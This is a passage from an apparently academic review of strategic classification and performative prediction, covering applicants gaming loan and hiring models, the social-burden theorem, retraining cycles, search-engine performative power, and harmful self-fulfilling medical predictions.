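Letting people game the model can still do harm. Hu and colleagues show that in some cases the modeller and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their features.

When places are limited, gaming can also take them from better-qualified people. In the loan example, the lender accepts exactly half of all applicants at the cut-off of 0.6875. Suppose it only has enough money for that many loans. If nobody could game, it would lend to everyone with a likelihood above 0.5. Instead, members of group A with likelihoods between 0.4375 and 0.5 take loans that would have gone to members of group B between 0.5 and 0.5625. One in 16 members of group B loses a loan this way. If gaming were equally hard for both groups, the better-qualified half would still get the loans, though many would have to game to keep their place.

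The harm is different when gaming becomes so easy that a feature no longer distinguishes people from one another. Generative AI may have done this to written job applications. In the Freelancer.com study, Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying. They compared applications made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones. Human employers read these proposals, but a model trained on them would have the same problem.

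By spring 2024, the value of a better-tailored proposal had fallen from the $26 mentioned earlier to about $15. After ChatGPT, tailoring also no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer effort from the proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

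The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. This and the other figures describe real applications, but they come from a comparison over time, not an experiment, so AI may not explain all of the change.

By contrast, the changes in hiring and in workers' surplus mentioned earlier come from Galdin and Silbert's simulated market, which holds everything except the proposals fixed. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs of doing the work, so they compete less well on price. Employers are 24% less likely to hire workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost. They are 39% more likely to hire those in the bottom fifth for ability and the top fifth for cost, though they still rarely do. Employers can't easily find the able workers by other means, because characteristics such as reputation and country explain only about 3% of the estimated variation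 in ability.

The simulation is an extreme case because it assumes that proposals reveal nothing, while real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Cui and colleagues provide a partial check from the same platform, which launched the AI tool in April 2023. They found no evidence that total hiring, job completion or wages changed over the next five months, though they call this result preliminary. Total hiring barely changes in the simulation either, and it can stay level even if employers hire less able people. But the simulation also predicts a 5% fall in wages, which did not show up in the real market.

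Cui and colleagues did find that the tool narrowed the differences between applicants. Workers who had previously written better-tailored letters gained less from access to it. As part of the shift towards job histories mentioned earlier, the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which could shut out able newcomers.

### When able applicants have to do more

When AI makes able applicants easier to imitate, they can be worse off even if employers can still identify them. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants with fixed ability who can buy AI assistance that employers don't see. The assistance saves weaker applicants more effort, so stronger applicants may have to produce much more to stand out. This extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves them on each piece.

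In Spence's example, the more productive workers need at least one unit of the signal to set themselves apart, which costs them 0.5. If AI lowers the cost per unit from 1 to 0.5 for the less productive and from 0.5 to 0.33 for the more productive, it takes two units to deter imitation, which cost the more productive workers 0.67. They therefore spend more to stand out, even though each unit costs everyone less. Vaccari shows that AI companies can profit from this, because better tools for weaker applicants lead stronger ones to buy more assistance.

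An employer could instead stop relying on whatever is easy to fake. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies an employer with a fixed number of places who sees applicants' credentials and work history but has to infer their other qualities from written material. Applicants differ in how easily they can inflate that material. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule for society, counting applicants' costs as well as the value of good hires, comes ever closer to ignoring the material altogether.

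Ignoring written applications saves applicants effort but disadvantages able people with weak credentials. Qian and Yu therefore propose hiring applicants with strong credentials directly and giving some of the others the option to apply in writing. Their results assume that, among people with the same credentials, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to hidden ability. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

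An employer that cares only about the quality of its hires may keep requiring written material from everyone, even when it no longer affects who gets the job. In one of Qian and Yu's cases, such a rule selects the same people as credentials alone would, but the burden of producing the material is nearly as great as the job's value to applicants. Dropping the requirement would spare them that burden without making the hires any worse, but the employer would gain nothing.

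## When the modeller's best rule imposes the highest burden

To anticipate people's reactions, a modeller has to make an assumption about how they behave. In the loan example, the lender chose a cut-off of 0.75 because it expected every applicant to know the rule and make her best response. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved in 2021 that this assumption, called standard microfoundations, leads to the highest optimal cut-off of any in a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, and therefore to the highest social burden. Izzo and colleagues cite this theorem when they say that optimising a model can maximise a negative externality.

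### What the theorem compares

The theorem concerns a single feature, such as a credit score, and a modeller who accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The higher a person's original score, the more likely she is to be qualified, and this likelihood passes 0.5 at τ0. Larger changes to the score are harder to make, and changing it doesn't affect whether she is qualified.

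People can react in any way that meets two conditions:

- Nobody spends more on changing her features than acceptance is worth to her.
- Anyone who gets in under one cut-off would also get in under any lower one.

Many kinds of people meet both conditions, including those who never react, those who misjudge the cut-off and fall short, and those who raise their scores more than they need to. As a third condition, the formal version of the theorem requires that, among people with the same original score, those who are truly qualified react in the same mix of ways as those who are not.

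For every such population, the most accurate cut-off, or the lowest if several tie, is no higher than τ*, the anticipating threshold under standard microfoundations (Proposition 3 in the paper). The social burden at that cut-off is also no higher than at τ*, since a higher cut-off is always harder for qualified people to reach (Corollary 4).

The proof compares τ* with any higher cut-off. Someone who starts at τ0 can reach τ* but no higher without overspending, so anyone who starts below τ0 can reach neither cut-off without overspending, and both rules reject them. Among people who start above τ0, the second condition means that everyone admitted under the higher cut-off is also admitted under τ*. Using τ* may admit others, but each is at least as likely to be qualified as not, so admitting them can't reduce accuracy. The modeller therefore never gains by setting the cut-off above τ*, whatever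 else is true of people's behaviour.

The third condition may fail if dishonest applicants understand the rule better than honest ones. Suppose that among applicants with likelihoods between 0.5 and 0.6, those who will default all move to a higher likelihood when they gain by it, but those who will repay never do. Everyone else best-responds. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender accepts every future defaulter in that range and nobody who would have repaid. The most accurate cut-off is 0.85, which classifies 74% of applicants correctly, compared with 69.5% at 0.75. Its burden is 0.819, well above the supposed maximum of 0.5625.

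Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a news report about one such applicant, a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved its loans. He took $30,000 from the lender in one day and disappeared.

The theorem's maximum is over assumptions about how people behave, not over the rules a modeller could choose, so it does not imply that every optimised model does as much harm as possible. The lender in the loan example could impose an even higher burden by going above τ*, but it would lose accuracy. Izzo and colleagues avoid this misreading by limiting their claim to some cases.

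If people best-respond, the high burden is part of the trade-off with accuracy that Milli and colleagues had already identified. The new result matters most when the modeller wrongly assumes that people best-respond.

### A lender who expects too much gaming

Suppose that a share p of the applicants in the loan example never react, and that they are spread evenly across all likelihoods. The lender's accuracy at a cut-off of τ is then

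A(τ) = (1 − p)(½ + a − a²) + p(½ + τ − τ²), with a = τ − 0.25.

The first part covers the applicants who climb and the second covers those who stay put. Accuracy is highest where the slope, 1 − 2τ + 0.5(1 − p), is zero, which gives

τ = 0.75 − 0.25p.

| Share who never react | Most accurate cut-off | Burden at that cut-off | Accuracy at that cut-off | Accuracy if the lender keeps 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
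| 0% | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.457 | 74% | 73.75% |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.366 | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.222 | 74% | 70% |

If 40% of applicants never react, a lender who wrongly keeps the cut-off at 0.75 loses one percentage point of accuracy. Applicants lose more, with an average utility of 0.325 instead of the 0.425 they would have at the right cut-off, and the burden is more than 50% higher.

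The lender may not notice a smaller mistake. If 20% of applicants never react, keeping the cut-off at 0.75 lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the burden is 23% higher than it needs to be.

### Do scores bunch at the cut-off?

Standard microfoundations predict that, with a cut-off of 0.75, everyone in the loan example who starts between 0.5 and 0.75 moves to exactly 0.75. This is easy to check, because the data should then show a quarter of all applicants at the cut-off and nobody just below it.

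Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if the original scores were spread smoothly, some bunching of this kind must appear whenever anyone reacts. It persists even when some people find it harder than others to change their scores, because that affects who moves but not where they move to. If people only roughly best-respond, some will overshoot and the spike will spread upwards, but the gap below the cut-off will remain because nobody would make the effort only to stop short of it.

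American credit scores don't show this pattern. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite data from 2003, when lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates. Scores ran from 300 to 850, with no visible jump in the number of people at 620. The paper also cites a study of Yelp, which rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star. Restaurants could gain customers by using fake reviews to get just past a rounding point, but the study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants there.

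New York's high school exit exams, by contrast, did show a jump. Students were five times as likely to score 65, the minimum pass, as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. The jump occurred because teachers graded their own schools' exams and raised scores that fell just short. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs. The state later moved to centralised grading, and the Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* reports that the tampering appeared to end soon afterwards.

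The teachers knew the cut-off and could set a score to the exact point. Students knew the cut-off too, but they couldn't control their scores so precisely, and the distribution of scores was smooth once teachers could no longer adjust them. Borrowers are like the students, because someone who pays off a credit card may have little idea how many points she will gain.

The smooth distribution of credit scores is therefore good evidence against exact best responses, but it doesn't show that few people try to raise their scores. As Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders also used different cut-offs and looked at other information. Both practices would blur any jump at 620.

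### The Kenyan field experiment

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in which people had money at stake and some could see the rule. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated digital lenders, which score borrowers on such data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

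The researchers first observed participants in weeks without incentives. They then offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Each additional US cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week. Gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

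In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn them. The table gives the standard rule for predicting income and the average changes in weekly behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

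| Behaviour | Payment per action | Change when the rule was hidden | Change when the rule was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625¢ | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395¢ | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Incoming texts | +0.065¢ | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

Participants who couldn't see the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who could see it made more calls and sent fewer texts. None of the six changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

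Jagadeesan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that people respond noisily even to a fully transparent rule, and that they both overshoot and undershoot the cut-off. The experiment supports this only in part. A large standard error doesn't show that individuals misread the rule, because it can also come from a small sample or ordinary changes in phone use. The experiment also had no cut-off, since the payment rose steadily with the score, within limits of 50 and 1,000 shillings (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2026, online appendix).

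The experiment also provides some evidence for assuming best responses. Björkegren and colleagues built a second rule on that assumption, using their measurements of how hard each behaviour was to change. It gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change, such as sending texts. When participants could see the rule being used, the second rule's average error across three predicted traits was $4.31, compared with $4.93 for the standard rule. Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23%. In the 2025 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues put the increase at 9.3% if the modeller switches to the second rule and discloses that instead.

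The assumption was less reliable for forecasting how much damage gaming would do. For income, the standard rule's predicted error once participants could see the rule was $4.66, but the actual error was $3.87. Across all three traits, the predicted error was $4.34 and the actual error was $4.93. The income result comes from only 91 weekly observations, so some of the difference for income may be chance.

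### The noisy-response model

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative in which each person misreads the rule slightly and best-responds to what she thinks it is. If the true cut-off is τ, she sees τ + η, where the error η is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Some people aim too low and miss the cut-off, others aim too high and do more than they need to, and some make no change because they think the cut-off is out of reach. The resulting distribution of scores is smooth, with no spike and no gap.

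The most accurate cut-off is lower for such a population. If everyone responded perfectly to τ*, every applicant with a likelihood above 0.5 would get in, so the lender would gain nothing by lowering it. When people misread the rule, some well-qualified applicants miss out at τ*. A slightly lower cut-off lets some of them in, and the only unqualified people it adds are just below 0.5, so they are almost as likely to repay as not. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that any amount of noise strictly lowers the burden when the cost of a change equals its distance. In their simulations, the burden keeps falling as the noise increases.

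In a simpler version of the noise in the loan example, half of the applicants think the cut-off is 0.05 higher than it is and half think it is 0.05 lower. Everyone who underestimates the cut-off and climbs falls short. Applicants who overestimate it aim 0.05 higher than they need to, so they get in if they climb, but they don't try if they start more than 0.2 below the true cut-off. The most accurate cut-off is 0.6, which is right in 74% of cases, compared with 71.75% if the lender kept 0.75.

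The burden at a cut-off of 0.6 is 0.288, about half the burden at 0.75. Yet the average applicant is no better off than in a population that responds perfectly to a cut-off of 0.75. Average utility is 0.375 in both cases, because applicants who misread the rule waste effort that the burden measure doesn't count. Qualified applicants do slightly better, with an average utility of 0.632 instead of 0.604.

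Applicants who are confused about the rule benefit when the lender takes their confusion into account. If the lender kept the cut-off at 0.75, their average utility would be only 0.225, so it is misleading to say that confusion is good for them because it lowers the burden.

The model has two other limitations. People in it act as if they were certain of what they see, whereas a real applicant who knew she might be wrong would probably leave a margin for error. The model also assumes that mistakes average out. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study people who systematically misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. They show that these biases can make the modeller better or worse off than if people were fully rational, and their user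 studies support the idea that people have such biases.

### Why retraining can go round in circles

A lender who doesn't want to assume anything about people's behaviour could keep retraining on new data. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the retraining never converges if some people best-respond and others never react, however small either group is.

Suppose again that 40% of applicants in the loan example never react, and that the lender starts with a cut-off of 0.5 and adjusts it in steps of 0.01. At first, retraining raises the cut-off, as it did for the invented lender, because most of the applicants who move up to it would default. After eleven increases, the cut-off reaches 0.61.

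By then, everyone who reacts has left the range just below the cut-off. The applicants still between 0.5 and 0.61 are those who never react, and most of them would repay. According to the data, the lender could accept them without accepting more people who game, so it lowers the cut-off to 0.5. Applicants with lower likelihoods then climb to 0.5, which the lender couldn't see from the data, and the cycle starts again.

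If everybody reacted, there would be nobody in that range to give the lender a reason to lower the cut-off again, and it could settle at about 0.625. With the mixed population, the cut-off moves between 0.5 and 0.61 indefinitely, so it never reaches the most accurate value of 0.65.

Noisy responses make these swings less severe. Because there is no spike at the cut-off and no gap below it, a small change in the rule changes the data only slightly. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that at least one cut-off is then always locally stable, meaning broadly that the modeller sees no benefit in a small adjustment. This remains true if some people never react. However, retraining may not find such a cut-off, and a large change may still look better to the modeller.

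Retraining can also fail when everyone reacts, if some people find gaming much easier than others. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a population in which half of the people find it ten times easier to change their behaviour than the other half. In the early rounds, retraining alternates between two rules, with squared errors of about 4,200 and 1,490 once people respond. On the data used to train them, both have errors below 2, so each looks good until the modeller deploys it. A rule that anticipates the response has an error of about 7.

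### Choosing an assumption or measuring behaviour

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue from their theorem that, morally, the modeller should not choose the model of behaviour that maximises the harm to others when several models are plausible.

Favouring the lower burden is reasonable when the modeller can't tell which model is right. Suppose the lender thinks that either everyone reacts or 40% never do. Either wrong guess loses it one percentage point of accuracy, but wrongly choosing 0.75 imposes a burden of 0.5625, while wrongly choosing 0.65 imposes only 0.366. The lender therefore has no good reason to risk the mistake that is worse for applicants. It could also choose 0.70 and lose at most a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy.

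But it gives little guidance as a general principle. A lender could comply by assuming that one applicant in a thousand never reacts, which would hardly change the cut-off. If the lender instead had to choose the plausible model with the lowest burden, it might have to assume that nobody reacts, since such a population also meets the theorem's conditions.

A stronger objection is that the modeller should measure how people behave instead of assuming it. If everyone does turn out to best-respond, the lender may still set a lower cut-off to spare applicants the burden. It should then defend that choice as a trade-off between accuracy and burden, rather than build it into a false assumption about applicants.

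Jagadeesan and colleagues also favour measurement. They suggest asking a sample of people what they think the rule is and using the answers to estimate σ. The modeller could then calculate a good cut-off without first trying out harmful ones. Their guarantee for this method is loose, though. With one feature, a 1% error in the estimate of σ² could in principle reduce accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

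Costs are harder to measure, and Björkegren and colleagues say an experiment like theirs is probably not feasible in many settings. As a cheaper alternative, they asked 177 people with various kinds of expertise to predict how participants would respond to the rewards. The predictions were a good guide to which behaviours were harder to change, with a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and measured costs. But the forecasters underestimated the costs, and so overestimated how much people would game.

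That kind of mistake can hurt everyone. If the lender in the loan example thought climbing cost half as much as it does, it would set the cut-off at 1 instead of 0.75. Its decisions would be no more accurate than if it had ignored gaming and used 0.5, and the burden on qualified applicants would be eight times as high.

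## How a model can do well by changing people for the worse

A modeller can gain when its model leaves people worse off, because people who fare worse can be easier to predict. But a lender that sets its cut-off too high by mistake gains nothing from the extra burden on applicants.

The model's gain comes from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into the loss on current data and steering, which is the change in loss when the model moves people to new data. Steering lowers the risk whenever the new data are easier to predict, whether people end up better or worse off.

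Suppose a lender charges borrowers a higher interest rate when its model predicts they are less likely to repay. One group of borrowers would repay 60% of the time at the usual rate, 80% at a reduced rate and 10% at a punitive rate. The lender scores a model by the squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome, which is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. The table compares three models, each of which correctly predicts the share of borrowers who will repay at the rate its prediction leads to.

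| Predicted chance of repaying | Resulting rate | Loss on current data | Change from moving borrowers | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Usual | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | Reduced | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10% | Punitive | 0.49 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

The model with the punitive rate fits current borrowers worst but has the lowest performative risk, because it makes 90% of borrowers default and predicts that they will. When a share q of borrowers repay, the lowest possible loss is q(1 − q). This is the same whether 10% or 90% repay, so a model can achieve low performative risk by making outcomes predictable, even if they are bad.

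A profit-seeking lender would reject the punitive model because defaults cost it money. But a company that sells risk scores to lenders and advertises their accuracy might not lose money when borrowers default.

A firm can also profit from steering people in harmful ways. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies the same split to any objective, using the example of a video platform that earns money from advertising. The platform could recommend addictive content to keep viewers watching. It could also reward creators for being consistent, which would make the popularity of their videos easier to predict.

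### Who has the power to steer

A modeller can gain from steering only if its choice of model affects people enough. Hardt and colleagues call this ability performative power. Let z(u) be person u's data now, and z_f(u) the data that person would have if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new model. The firm's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

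where dist measures how far apart two sets of data are. In words, it is the largest average change that the firm could cause with any action open to it. The choice of distance determines which kind of power the formula measures. For video creators it might be the cost of changing their videos, and for viewers it might be the extra hours they spend on extreme content.

The main theorem compares a firm that simply fits a model to current data with one that chooses the performatively optimal model:

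PR(fitted model) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4LP.

Here L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the data. Any model leads to data within P of the present data, so the data from any two models are within 2P of each other. Switching between these two sets of data can change a given model's loss by at most 2LP. The comparison requires this switch once for the fitted model and once for the optimal one, which gives the factor of 4.

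If L is 1 and the firm can move people by only 0.01 on average, steering can improve its performative risk by at most 0.04. A firm with no power to move people can do no better than ordinary learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. They give the example of traffic predictions, which can redirect traffic if millions of drivers use the service but have less effect if a competitor takes some of those drivers. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so even a powerful firm may gain little from steering.

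In strategic classification, the firm's power comes from how much more its service is worth to people than their best alternative. Applicants in the loan example raise their likelihood by at most 0.25, because a loan is worth 1 and each increase of 0.1 costs 0.4. If they could get something worth 0.6 elsewhere, the loan would be worth only 0.4 more than the alternative, and nobody would raise their likelihood by more than 0.1.

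A firm's power is greatest when it can set a different rule for each person. With a single cut-off of 0.75, only applicants with likelihoods between 0.5 and 0.75 change anything, and average spending across all applicants is 0.125. If the lender could set each applicant's cut-off 0.25 above her likelihood, or at 1 if that is lower, average spending would be 0.875, seven times as much.

Competition can remove this power. Hardt and colleagues prove that if two firms offer identical services, people always choose the better deal, and neither firm will run at a loss, then each firm's power is zero in equilibrium. The result resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of the same product are enough to drive the price down to cost.

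Zero power doesn't guarantee a good result for applicants, though. Suppose that in the loan example a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it. A single lender makes the most profit at a cut-off of 0.75. Two identical lenders would undercut each other until neither made a profit. They would then be lending to everyone, including the half who will default. Nobody would have to game to get a loan, but many would get one they couldn't repay.

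Firms that have no power individually can also change people collectively. In another version of the model, people are spread evenly across many firms with the same objective. As the number of firms grows, their rules approach a performatively stable model, because each firm takes the data as given. In the loan example, that could be a cut-off of 0.625. If the firms colluded, they would have a monopolist's power and choose the optimal cut-off of 0.75, which places a higher burden on applicants. Applicants spend effort on gaming in both cases, even though no firm intends to steer them when the firms compete.

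### Measuring a search engine's power

A firm's power is defined as the largest effect that any of its actions could have, so the effect of any one action is a lower bound on that power. Researchers can therefore find a lower bound by testing a single action, without knowing the firm's objective or how its system works.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for online search. Their question came from a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting its rivals. The European Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

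The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid adverts and shopping boxes, with or without a swap. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

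| Change to the page | Share of clicks that the affected result lost |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 44% |
| First result moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
| First result moved down one place, with a shopping box added | 53% |
| First result moved down one place, with adverts and a shopping box added | 66% |

Moving the first result down one place reduced its share of all clicks from 43% to 24%. The estimates with shopping boxes come from the 3.2% of cases where Google would normally show one. The researchers inferred the effect of adding a box or advert from what happened when they hid it.

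Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors come through Google, that the site ranks in the top two for 70% of those visits, and that the average effect over the two positions is four fifths of 66%. Multiplying these figures gives about 30%. The 80% figure is close to what the Commission reported for price-comparison sites, but the other two assumptions are illustrative.

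The experiment also shows why click data are a poor check on a ranking. Under every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Retraining on those clicks would therefore support almost any order the search engine had chosen, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's usual order seemed to reflect relevance somewhat, because the result it normally puts first got more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

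The participants were people the researchers contacted personally, so they may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment measures Google's power to move clicks, but not whether users were worse off for clicking on something else.

### When better accuracy comes from harm

Clicks are at most a rough measure of what is good for users. Patients' survival is much closer to what medicine should improve, but even a model that predicts survival can become more accurate by reducing it.

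van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. It trains a model on past records, which show that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. Doctors therefore stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

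Hospitals often judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

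Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours, but raises the survival rate of the others from 20% to 40%.

| | Patients with fast-growing tumours get radiotherapy | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When the hospital starts using the model, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. If we treat the model as predicting survival for slow-growing tumours and death for fast-growing ones, its accuracy also rises, from 60% to 70%. The model is better at identifying who will die because some of those patients no longer get the treatment that would have saved them.

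The same table shows how a helpful model's accuracy can get worse. If the hospital had treated nobody before and then used the same predictions to treat the patients at highest risk, twenty more patients would have survived, but the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then have withdrawn the model.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when each of these happens in a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The model leads it to treat only one group, so outcomes can change for only one of them. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens, which means that either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the group with the worse prognosis has deteriorated. To tell which, we need to know whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

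If doctors now use the model to treat only patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC means that the model did harm if they used to treat everyone, and that it helped if they used to treat no one. Both results hold however accurate the model is on historical data, so validating it on more past patients before use would not remove the risk.

In numerical simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared even when treatment effects were not unusually strong, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The paper uses no patient data, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. The setting is also simpler than most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others.

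Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which have the legitimate aim of sparing patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that probably won't help them. In the radiotherapy example, the other 80 patients with fast-growing tumours avoid side effects, and whether they survive six months doesn't change. Some might choose to avoid the side effects even at the risk of an earlier death. An evaluation that counts only survival would miss this benefit, but the AUC measures neither it nor the harm.

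### Why calibration doesn't solve the problem

Another common test, calibration, would detect the harm, at least at first. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The hospital's model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving, but after deployment only 20% of them survive.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing that matters. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration, but so must a harmful one, so the loss shows only that outcomes have changed.

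Retraining removes even this sign. If the hospital fits the model to the new data, it will predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors will have even more reason not to treat them, and 20% will survive. The new model is calibrated and has a higher AUC than the original, so anyone who evaluates it only on recent records will find nothing wrong.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a pattern could become permanent. Its example is ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model might put stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in that group. If the technology later improved enough to help them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would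 receive ECMO.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the same concern about judgements that further treatment is pointless. When doctors withdraw treatment on that basis, the patient usually dies, which seems to confirm the judgement. The paper suggests that a model could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It could also learn from patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prognosis. Both methods need patients whose care did not follow the model, and there will be fewer of them as more hospitals rely on it.

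Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that recent guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focuses on monitoring predictive performance, although regulators could look for harm to patients directly.

### A warning that should prove wrong

Schools use predictions for the opposite purpose. An early-warning system identifies students who may drop out so that teachers can help them, and it succeeds when those students graduate. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) call a high-risk label a prophecy that ought to negate itself.

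Wisconsin's system used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and features of the school. It labelled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. Perdomo and colleagues examined its predictions for about 215,000 students in eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk later graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC for these predictions was 0.80.

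These figures don't show whether the warnings helped. An earlier study had put the AUC at 0.86, and we would expect a fall to 0.80 if schools had helped some at-risk students graduate, but also if the model were less accurate than its designers thought. Similarly, students graduated more often than predicted, which could mean that the warnings worked or that the scores had underestimated their chances from the start.

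To separate these explanations, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. The system turned a continuous score into labels, so students just on either side of a cut-off were almost identical except for their label. Any sudden difference in their graduation rates was therefore probably an effect of the label.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
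|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimates also apply only to students near the cut-offs, not to those at the greatest risk, who might have responded differently.

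A label can't help a student unless somebody acts on it. Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but didn't require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did. The small and uncertain effect could therefore mean that schools rarely offered extra help, or that the help they offered didn't work.

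The system may also have directed help away from some students who needed it. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Schools that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

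The paper questions whether schools needed individual predictions at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and students' chances of graduating varied much less within schools than between them. The paper argues that choosing students by the characteristics of their school and district would have raised graduation rates by at least as much, even though those characteristics predict individual outcomes slightly less accurately. This argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, and it may not apply where schools are less segregated by income and race.

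### When several predictions would come true

A modeller who publishes predictions about a group can sometimes choose among several that would all prove correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to a debate in economics. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a forecast and so invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that people's reactions need not invalidate a forecast.

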